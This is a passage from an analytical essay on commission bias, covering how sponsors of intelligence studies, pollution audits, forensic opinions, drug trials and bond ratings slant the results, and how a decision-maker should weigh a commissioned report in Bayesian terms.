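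They duly produced a more sombre estimate, in which the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. They thought it might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had about 235, although a 1979 Soviet pledge to build no more than 30 a year explains part of the gap. When they found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, they suggested that it might have one that American intelligence had missed. They were treating a lack of evidence as a reason for alarm, so no discovery could have reassured them.

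The CIA's own estimates were also too high. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces between 1974 and 1986. Team B had therefore pushed the estimates in the wrong direction, at least on numbers.

Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* in 1986. He argued that the panel was never meant to be balanced, because the CIA's analysts already represented the other view and the purpose was to see how strong a case the critics could make. He thought the panel's real subject was Soviet thinking about nuclear war, and that the analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet generals reasoned like American ones. The CIA had also underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s, so the critics' suspicion was reasonable.

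Much of this is fair, and a panel of advocates can be useful if its readers treat it as advocacy. But nobody convened a panel of experts who thought the CIA was too pessimistic, and later evidence suggests that such a panel's numbers would have been more accurate. Because the only challengers thought the official estimate was too low, any compromise had to raise it. A Senate subcommittee objected in 1978 that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion. The panel's members may have been entirely sincere, and nobody had to pressure them to reach their conclusions.

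### Would a decision-maker mislead itself?

The general's motive for shaping a report is obvious, but it is less clear why the minister would let him, or would shape a study of her own plan, when she will have to live with the result.

This objection is strong given her figures. She puts the chance of success at 40 per cent. With a perfect study, she would attack only if the plan would work, so the study is worth 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, to her. A team that always approves is worth nothing if she ignores it, and if she believes it, she attacks at an expected loss of 1. A minister who thought only about this decision would pay for an honest study and turn down a team that always approves, even if it were free.

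Psychologists would say that she doesn't fully choose what she believes. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda reviewed experiments on how wishes affect judgement. She concluded that people come to believe what they want only when they can assemble a justification that looks reasonable. A commissioned report is such a justification. Small self-deceptions also do little harm on average. If the true chance is 59 per cent and the minister talks herself into 61, she attacks at an expected loss of only 0.05. The objection is therefore stronger against large errors than small ones, although a leader who deceives herself can't keep her errors small.

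Chamberlain may be an example. According to Grimwood, he told the cabinet in September 1938 that he had flown up the Thames and imagined a German bomber flying the same course over thousands of homes. He hated war and feared bombing, so he had reason to welcome a report that war could not save Czechoslovakia.

Even a minister who sincerely wants the truth can get a biased assessment if her subordinates expect her to trust reports that match her opinion. The economist Canice Prendergast explained how in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager often can't check a subordinate's report directly, so she judges it partly by whether it agrees with what she already thinks. The subordinate knows this and shifts his report towards what he guesses she thinks. She then mistakes the reflection of her own view for confirmation. Endo's recollection of the Akimaru unit fits this account. Analysts who saw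 Gabbard dismiss the National Intelligence Council's acting chairperson would have had a clearer idea of her opinion.

Organisations within a government also compete for money. The minister may want an accurate figure while the services that supply it want larger budgets. Grimwood gives the example of the Royal Air Force. Hugh Trenchard, its head from 1919, promoted strategic bombing while he was fighting to keep the air force in existence through heavy spending cuts. By 1935 British ministers feared a "knock-out blow" from the air. At a meeting that February, the head of the army warned against exaggerating this and said he didn't believe an air attack could paralyse the country. The head of the air force answered that the side that struck first might deal a blow from which the other could not recover. Ministers accepted his view. Chamberlain, as chancellor, had already halved the extra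 money proposed for the army and raised the share of the home air force.

The German air staff did not treat Britain as a target until February 1938, and that May it concluded that its bombers would need bases in the Netherlands and Belgium to reach it. Neither service chief was necessarily dishonest in 1935. Officers who spend their careers in aircraft tend to believe that aircraft win wars, and their budget depends on other people believing it.

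Rivalry between services can lead to silence as well as exaggeration. Japan's navy had long justified its claims to steel and money by saying it was preparing to fight the United States, so its admirals could hardly tell the army that they expected to lose. Ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* reports that as late as March 1941, the Navy General Staff had completed only an extremely rough study of strategy for a war against America and Britain. Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, describes policy papers that put off getting to the point so that nobody would dissent. Each service could then accept the text without giving up its own plans.

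Often, though, the decision-maker is promoting a decision and uses the report to persuade others rather than to deceive herself. The audience may be a cabinet, a Congress that has to vote, or an ally she wants to join in or stay out. The public version of the Iraq estimate, which expressed fewer doubts than the classified text, had such an audience.

Comparing the date of a study with the date of the leader's decision gives a rough indication of whether the study was meant to inform the leader or persuade others. According to McMenamin, Chamberlain said on 20 March 1938 that he had abandoned any idea of guaranteeing Czechoslovakia. The cabinet did not discuss the Chiefs' report until 22 March. Chamberlain may already have heard the Chiefs' opinion privately, but his colleagues were still deciding, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told them that no government could ignore such a melancholy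 document.

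## How large the bias is

These cases don't show how large the commission bias was, because nobody ordered the same study twice. Chamberlain received one report from the Chiefs of Staff, and no neutral minister asked them the same question that week. Researchers have made such comparisons in less secretive fields, where many assessors judge similar things and someone can vary who hires them. The most informative experiment involved polluting factories in western India.

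### The same auditors under two arrangements

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for them.

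At these plants the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats more closely were paid more. The other plants hired auditors as before. Near the end of the experiment the engineers repeated some readings there too, but those auditors had no warning that this might happen.

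One of the pollutants was soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors paid by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors had favoured figures slightly under the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not remarkably clean.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
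|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with the engineers' (all pollutants) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Of these studies, the one in the last row comes closest to measuring commission bias directly. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported about 84 per cent of readings within the limit, while the engineers found about 56 per cent. The new arrangement removed roughly four-fifths of that gap.

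Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it. Firms changed their reporting depending on how they got the work and who might check it, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms joining the new scheme while dishonest ones stayed out.

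Average pollution at plants with assigned auditors also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This makes sense because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a reading slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

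The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. Every plant in the new scheme got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and there were too few plants to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts would work alone. A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks his readings, and repeat measurements help little if plants can still choose auditors known to be lenient. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and the pollution that auditors reported at assigned plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at that point. This suggests that the bonus helped, if nothing else changed at the same time. But assigned auditors had reported more pollution from the start, so the bonus doesn't explain all of the improvement.

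Part of the 28.8 points may also reflect cheap audits rather than auditors favouring the plants. Plants that hired their own auditor paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the readings they reported. Some also reported very clean plants as just under the limit, which didn't help those plants and looks like a way of saving work. But auditors who invented readings still had to choose what to report, and they nearly always chose a figure within the limit.

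### How little it takes to create a side

The auditors in Gujarat had an obvious financial reason to please the plants. In an American experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013) tested whether experts would favour a client even without a long relationship to protect. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard instruments that courts use to judge the risk of reoffending.

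Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means an expert on the prosecution's side would score the offender higher than an expert on the defence's side about 73 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected without bias.

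Experts using the PCL-R judge psychopathic traits such as a lack of remorse, for a total score of up to 40. The Static-99R relies mainly on facts from the offender's record. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than defence experts did in each of the three main cases, and the gap on the Static-99R was smaller. When the researchers paired a prosecution expert with a defence expert, as at trial, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of pairs. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) puts the share at over a quarter and adds that chance alone should produce such a gap only 2 per cent of the time.

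These figures overstate commission bias in one respect, because the experiment compared two interested parties who wanted opposite answers. If both sides had equal influence, each moved the PCL-R score about one and a half points from the score a neutral client's expert would have given.

In another respect the figures are too low, because Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, while real lawyers can choose an expert who already leans their way. Earlier studies of court cases found that experts' opinions tended to match their clients' interests. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such studies can't show whether the client influenced the expert or picked a sympathetic one. The experiment shows that influence alone is enough to produce a difference, but it leaves out whatever the choice of expert would add.

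Later experiments have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026) reports an experiment in Germany in which 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. Otzipka and Volbert told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for the opinion. The participants' ratings of how credible the allegation was did not differ significantly between the three groups. However, when asked what had persuaded them, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The paper also describes two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters and case materials, only one of which produced a bias.

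The German result on evidence only just reached statistical significance, and the sample was smaller than planned, so it shouldn't carry much weight. But it suggests that a reader who compares only the final figures could miss some of the bias. Two teams might both give the minister's offensive a 50 per cent chance of success, while one fills its report with reasons to attack and the other with reasons to wait. A minister who remembers the reasons better than the number would get a different impression from each report.

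Half of the German participants used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no measurable difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence. An analyst's bias towards a client can also affect how they mark the items in the table.

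### Sound methods and favourable results

Drug trials are a harder test of whether better methods would cure the bias, since most follow stricter rules than any pollution audit or military study. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. They found 42 reports, 33 of them sponsored by companies. They removed the drugs' names from the abstracts and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsor which drug each abstract favoured. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of the sponsored studies.

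Honest selection of trials can't explain the pattern in the title, even though a company could reach a high winning rate by running trials only when it has good reason to expect its drug to win. If olanzapine is better than risperidone and risperidone is better than quetiapine, quetiapine should not also be better than olanzapine, as long as "better" means the same thing each time.

"Better" often meant different things in different comparisons. One drug may reduce symptoms more while the other causes less weight gain, so each manufacturer can truthfully stress the result that suits it. Heres and colleagues also found possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording. A rival drug looks ineffective if the trial gives too little of it, and causes more side effects if the dose is too high or rises too fast. Most of the problems they found were subtle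 enough for a reader to accept easily.

A later study gives a reason not to dismiss the sponsored trials altogether. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants, mainly comparing changes in patients' scores on a standard symptom scale. Olanzapine did better than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. On this measure, two of the three claims in the earlier title were right and one was wrong. The ranking held up fairly well when the researchers allowed for industry sponsorship.

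The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of a trial. Heres and colleagues looked at which drug the abstract favoured, while the meta-analysis pooled the scores. If the sponsors had mostly falsified their measurements, the pooled scores would probably not have produced such an orderly ranking. Much of the bias seems to have come from the choice of comparison and from how the company interpreted the numbers.

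The broadest evidence on sponsorship comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed research comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. It updated an earlier review and covered 75 papers in total. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. The ratio for favourable conclusions was higher, at 1.34. In six papers that allowed the comparison, the conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results.

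Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether patients and doctors knew who was receiving which drug. They did slightly better on the second check. Big companies have the money to run good trials, and regulators require them to.

The checks cover how a team carries out a trial once it has chosen its question. A reviewer who used them would pass a well-run comparison between a new drug and a poorly chosen dose of an old one. The reviewer would also pass the 65 per cent estimate that an honest team reached using the general's assumptions. The engineers in Gujarat could expose false readings by measuring again, but repeating a drug trial with the same doses would reproduce its bias.

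The 1.27 ratio has two limits as a measure of commission bias. Many of the sponsored and independent studies concerned different products, and companies may drop products that look weak before paying for a large trial, so some of the difference could reflect good judgement about what to test. The ratio also measures how often results were favourable, not how favourable they were, so it can't be converted into percentage points to subtract from a sponsor's estimate. Cochrane Primary Care's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers had examined the size of the effect, but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine.

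### Who pays for a bond rating

Rating agencies changed who pays for their bond ratings, which allows a cleaner comparison of paying clients. A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of investors. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974, when it made the same change.

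Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain the rise.

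S&P also gave higher ratings only to bonds from which it could expect larger fees or whose credit quality was lower, which is the pattern a conflict of interest would produce. An agency that had merely adopted more generous standards would have had no reason to single out those bonds.

Jiang and colleagues compared S&P with an agency that issuers were already paying, so they did not show that S&P's later ratings were less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 and about right afterwards. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with more direct evidence on accuracy and motive. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored complex debt after its sale judged it more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid, and found that their ratings differed more when the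 issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), both S&P and Moody's reached settlements with the American government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis. Defenders of issuer payment usually argue that an agency depends on its reputation and would be foolish to risk it for one fee. The argument is strongest for a large agency with many clients, since no single client matters much. But reputation evidently didn't protect investors in this case, perhaps because an agency is paid immediately, while a rating can take years to prove wrong.

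Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business. But he argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make ratings more accurate, because an agency with no reason to flatter the issuer may also have no reason to work hard. The Gujarat experiment is consistent with that worry, since its auditors not only stopped working for a client who wanted a good result but were also paid a fee that covered proper measurements and faced repeat checks.

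Investors aren't necessarily neutral either. Someone who owns a bond may prefer a high rating, and someone who has bet against it may prefer a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured their investor client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. The researchers called their evidence preliminary, but it matters for the minister because an investor, unlike a factory or a drug company, is supposed to use the assessment to make a decision.

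### From auditors to armies

In most of this research, an interested party commissions an assessment to persuade someone else. The plant wants to satisfy the regulator, the lawyer wants to convince the court, and the drug company wants doctors to prescribe its product. A general who takes a study of his own offensive to the minister is in much the same position. The client's interest biases auditors, psychiatrists and rating agencies, and it very probably biases military assessors in the same direction.

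There is much less evidence about a minister who commissions a study of her own plan and has nobody else to persuade. The research on investor-paid ratings is the nearest parallel, but even there an investor may care what the market thinks of a bond he owns. The forensic experiment helps a little, because experts became biased just from believing they were working for one side, without a bribe or a long relationship. A staff college team that knows the minister likes the plan could react the same way.

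But she could lose an army by acting on a flattering answer, so unlike a prosecutor, she has a reason to tell the team that she would reward an unwelcome finding, and the team may believe her. None of these studies tested whether such an assurance works. Researchers could run a cheap experiment by giving sixty staff officers the same written plan, telling a third that their commander favoured it, a third that he opposed it and a third nothing, and comparing their estimates of its chance of success.

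The forensic studies are a better guide to the direction of the bias in military assessments than to its size. They suggest that the bias grows with the room for judgement, since the gap was wider on the PCL-R than on the more factual instrument. Otzipka and Volbert describe similar findings by McAuliff and Arter, whose experts favoured their clients particularly when the evidence was ambiguous. Someone else can check a count of enemy battalions, but rating their effectiveness takes more judgement, as scoring a person's lack of remorse does. If the pattern holds in war, a commissioned comparison of forces could have accurate totals but badly slanted ratings of effectiveness.

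Drug trials are probably a better guide to military studies than the Gujarat audits are. In most armies, an officer who made up data would risk his career, and the plan's supporters seldom need made-up data. They can get much of what they want from a competent study by choosing what it compares. Chamberlain did this when he left the Soviet Union off his list of allies, much as a drug company does when it picks the dose of its rival's drug.

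As a rough guide to scale, the estimates of the five teams that might have studied the offensive had a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. If these teams showed the largest client effect found among the forensic experts, a team would report about 9 points more for the general than for an opponent of the attack, and perhaps 4.5 points more than for a disinterested client. By hiring the most optimistic team, the general also gains 13.6 points over the average of the five. The experiments that assigned assessors at random couldn't measure that gain.

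## What a commissioned report is worth as evidence

Even if the minister knows that commissioned studies lean towards the client, she still needs to know how far the favourable one on her desk should raise her estimate from 40 per cent, and whether that takes her past 60. This depends on how likely such a study is to come out favourable if the attack would succeed, and how likely if it would fail. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. If the study would have come out favourable either way, the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from it.

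In the Gujarat audits, auditors hired by the plants passed at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit for soot and dust. A plant that met the limit was therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as one that broke it. With a likelihood ratio that low, a pass was almost no evidence that a plant met the limit.

Suppose the staff college does much better, and its team reports favourably with probability 0.8 if the attack would succeed and 0.2 if it would fail. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so by Bayes's rule a favourable report multiplies the minister's odds by 4. Her odds at 40 per cent are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. They rise to 8 to 3, a chance of 8/11, or about 73 per cent, so she attacks.

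If the same calculation is done with 1,000 plans like this one, 400 would succeed and 600 would fail. The team approves 320 of the good plans and 120 of the bad ones. Of the 440 favourable reports, 320 are right, which is again 73 per cent. Of the 560 unfavourable reports, 80 concern plans that would have succeeded, so an unfavourable report lowers her estimate of the plan's chance of success to 14 per cent.

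She gains 2 from a success and loses 3 from a failure. If she attacks only on a favourable report, she has a 0.32 chance of attacking and succeeding and a 0.12 chance of attacking and failing, so her expected gain is 0.32 × 2 − 0.12 × 3, or 0.28. With a perfect study it would be 0.8.

### Three studies, one report

Now suppose the general orders three studies from separate teams, each as good as the staff college's, and shows the minister a favourable one if he gets one. If the attack would succeed, all three studies are unfavourable with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, so he has a favourable one to show with probability 0.992. If it would fail, all three are unfavourable with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so he has one to show with probability 0.488.

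The likelihood ratio of the report she sees is therefore 0.992/0.488, or about 2.03. This raises her odds from 0.67 to 1.36, a chance of about 58 per cent, at which she should refuse.

If she learns that all three are unfavourable, the ratio is 0.008/0.512, or 1/64. Her odds fall to 1 to 96, a chance of about 1 per cent.

The same favourable report should raise the minister's confidence that an attack would succeed to 73 per cent if it was the only study, but only to 58 per cent if the general picked it from three. If she doesn't know about the other two, she will attack whenever he shows her a favourable report and lose 0.08 on average, so she would do better to ban studies. If she saw all three and followed the majority, the studies would be worth 0.53 to her on average.

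| Studies the general orders | Likelihood ratio of a favourable report he shows | Minister's estimate after seeing it | Her estimate if all are unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 73% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 58% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 43% | close to 0 |

If she knows how many studies the general ordered, his best choice is two. He then has a 60 per cent chance of getting a favourable report, compared with 44 per cent from a single study, and the report still raises her confidence above the 60 per cent she needs to attack. With three studies, a favourable report would no longer raise it that far. But if she can't tell whether he ordered one or three, and thinks each equally likely, a favourable report raises her confidence to 63 per cent and she attacks, so he can safely order three.

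These figures apply when the teams make their mistakes independently. If the general tells all three to assume that the enemy's ally stays out, they will tend to be wrong together. He then gains less by choosing among them, but the minister also learns much less from seeing all three agree.

### When silence counts against the sponsor

A decision-maker might reason that a general with a good study would show it, and so treat his silence as bad news. The economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) applies this reasoning to a salesman who earns a commission on the quantity a buyer orders. He may withhold facts about the product or describe them vaguely, but he can't lie about them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to her.

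The earlier example of five teams, whose estimates would be 35, 42, 48, 55 and 62 per cent, shows why. Suppose the minister knows that the general has a study from one of these teams, each equally likely, and that she will commit more divisions the higher the figure. A general with the 62 shows it. Silence would therefore mean one of the other four, whose average is 45, so a general with the 55 does better to show it. Silence then means an average of about 42, so a general with the 48 shows it. That lowers the average to 38.5, so a general with the 42 shows it. Only a general with the 35 has no reason to show his study, and the minister can then infer the figure from his silence. Economists call this *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) contains a version of the argument that Milgrom considered essentially the same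 as his own.

The same reasoning applies to vague wording. If a salesman claims that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer may infer that the product doesn't exceed it by much. A general who could claim a 60 per cent chance of success would claim it, so a minister who reads "at least 50 per cent" should take it as 50.

The argument works only if the reader knows that something is missing. Milgrom assumes that his buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. Ministers usually can't check that claim. Suppose this minister's estimate starts at 70 per cent, high enough for her to attack unless something changes her mind, and the general tells her nothing. If she knows that he has a study, she infers that it was unfavourable, lowers her estimate to 37 per cent, and refuses.

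But suppose there is an even chance that he never ordered a study. Silence then has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the attack would succeed, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it would fail. The likelihood ratio is 2/3, so her estimate falls only to 61 per cent and she attacks. When generals often have no study, one with a bad study can stay silent without lowering her estimate much.

The inference also weakens when a sponsor has an innocent reason to keep quiet. A leaked study could ruin the surprise of an attack, as ministers feared over the Dardanelles, so even a general with the 62 might withhold it. More informants don't necessarily solve this. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, a reader can be worse off with additional informants, because under some conditions each discloses less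 when the others disclose more.

### A sponsor who hides nothing

Forcing the general to publish every study wouldn't fully protect her either, because he could still gain from choosing how each study is designed. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model has to report the full outcome of his investigation and controls only its design, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

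The judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation she acquits everybody, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that wins the prosecutor the most convictions incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

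The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent. Each conviction is reasonable given the evidence she has.

For the minister's offensive, the general's best study is favourable whenever the attack would succeed and in four out of nine cases when it would fail. It is favourable two-thirds of the time, and a favourable result raises her estimate of the chance of success to exactly 60 per cent. She then attacks, but her expected gain is zero, so the study is worth nothing to her. Asking only whether the attackers can take the river crossings, and not whether they can hold them, has much the same effect, because every plan that would succeed passes and so do many that would fail.

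Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that their assumption of truthful reporting is strong, but they show that the sponsor may conceal results without changing the outcome, as long as the reader knows the design and can verify any results the sponsor does show. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the harder case, where the report may not be truthful. In one of its examples, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message of the leader's choice, and the firm reading it can't tell which. If the staff college were in that position, with a one-in-four chance that the general dictated its report, a favourable report would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.40 and would raise the minister's confidence to 59 per cent, just short of her threshold.

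The general also has to know the minister's threshold. A study that makes her exactly 60 per cent confident is useless to him if she requires 65. Robertson finds that a prosecutor still benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion. A general who is unsure of the minister's threshold therefore has some reason to order a stricter study than he would like. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants.

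Slanted designs benefit whoever commissions the report here because the minister's decision is all or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician choosing a policy on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how far his aims diverge from the politician's. They note that this result doesn't fit well with the evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. Possible explanations are that the intended readers aren't fully rational, that lobbyists distort results afterwards, or that the real incentives differ from those in the model. Drug approval is a yes-or-no decision, which gives the last explanation some support, but the other two are hard to dismiss.

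### Who should decide when there is enough evidence

The example so far assumes that the general's studies are free. In practice, research takes money and months, and somebody has to decide when to stop. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a sponsor who pays for research as it proceeds, publishes the results, and wants approval whether or not the project is good. They compare three ways of organising the decision.

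When the sponsor controls the research, he may ask for approval only once, and the decision-maker must say yes or no on the evidence so far. He stops researching as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for her to approve. In a second arrangement, she can keep asking for more research without committing to a standard. In a third, she announces a standard in advance and keeps to it. American drug regulation moved through roughly this sequence. At first, companies chose when to sell a drug and left doctors to judge it. A 1938 law, passed after an elixir killed about 106 people, let the regulator demand more evidence. Amendments in 1962, passed after thalidomide caused birth defects, let it set standards before the research began.

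The minister's case shows why a promise matters. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the general and each study costs him 0.3. If one favourable report is enough for approval, he has a 44 per cent chance of getting it. His expected gain after paying for the study is 0.14, so he orders it, and the minister gains her 0.28.

But once the favourable report arrives, she would like another. Attacking at once is worth 0.64 to her, while waiting for a second study and attacking only if it is also favourable is worth 1.0, if the delay does no harm. The general would pay for that second study, since he now has a 64 per cent chance of getting the result he needs. But he can foresee her demand for it at the start, when his chance of two favourable reports is only 28 per cent and his expected bill is 0.43, so he never orders the first. She refuses the attack at 40 per cent, and both are worse off than if she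 had promised to be satisfied with one report.

Henry and Ottaviani reach the same result in general. Both parties do better when the decision-maker announces a standard than when she leaves it open, and the best standard to announce is more lenient than the one she would otherwise insist on. Of the arrangements they compare, sponsor control leads to the most approvals of bad projects and the fewest refusals of good ones, while an open-ended standard leads to the fewest approvals of bad projects and the most refusals of good ones.

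If research is free and delay does no harm, an announced standard is best because it eliminates both errors. Their more surprising result is that sponsor control does more good overall once research is expensive enough. A strict decision-maker doesn't pay for the research she demands, so she demands a lot of it, and sponsors give up on good projects after a little bad news.

That conclusion counts the sponsor's gain from approval as part of the overall good. This is reasonable for a drug company, whose revenue is somebody else's payment for a medicine, but much less so for a general whose gain is a promotion. If only the decision-maker's benefit counts, the ranking doesn't reverse. When the sponsor controls the studies, she learns nothing of value, because he stops at the point where approving and refusing are worth the same to her. A minister who gives the general's career little weight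 should therefore set the standard herself, though she still has to count what the studies cost the army.

A regulator that takes the cost of research into account should sometimes prevent it from starting. American drug companies need permission to begin trials on people. Henry and Ottaviani cite a count that found the regulator put 8.9 per cent of 1,410 applications on hold in 2013. It later authorised about half of the applications it had held.

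### Advice against the adviser's bias

The minister may still benefit from consulting interested advisers. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational decision-maker can have good reason to consult a biased adviser even when a neutral one costs no more. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a danger in a way that one from a neutral adviser can't.

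A hawk might recommend attacking in 98 per cent of cases when the attack would succeed and in 70 per cent when it would fail. His support is then weak evidence that an attack would succeed, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. He opposes 2 per cent of good attacks and 30 per cent of bad ones, so his opposition has a ratio of 1/15. This is stronger evidence against attacking than an unfavourable report from the staff college, which has a ratio of 1/4.

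| Minister's estimate before advice | After the staff college reports unfavourably | After the hawk advises against attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 4% |
| 70% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 69% | 38% |

A minister who starts at 90 per cent will order the attack whatever the staff college reports, so its study is worthless to her. The hawk could still change her mind by advising against it. Hence Calvert's odd conclusion that it can be rational to seek advice from people who already lean the same way, even though to an outsider this looks like a leader surrounding herself with supporters.

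A biased adviser's surprising recommendation is useful only if several things are true. The decision-maker has to know which way he leans and roughly how strongly. His advice must also depend on the facts, at least occasionally. An adviser who reasons as Team B did about Soviet submarine detection will never make a surprising recommendation. And an adviser who objects to a military plan must do so because the plan is bad, not because he wants the same divisions for an offensive of his own.

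The hawk's surprising advice is useful only if it can also change her decision. If she starts out 40 per cent confident in the offensive, his support raises her confidence to 48 per cent and his opposition lowers it to 4, and she refuses either way. She would learn more from someone who dislikes offensives but recommends this one.

Advisers may also change their advice depending on who else is consulted. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her aims, one who is better informed but more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to exclude the friendly adviser so that the informed one stays truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the informed adviser. Calvert's argument is therefore safer for an adviser with a settled habit of mind than for one who calculates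 the effect of each recommendation.

### Judging a report by its arguments

The general could object that who commissioned a report has no bearing on whether it is sound, just as a proof is no less valid if a tobacco company paid for it. On this view, the minister should read the report instead of asking who ordered it.

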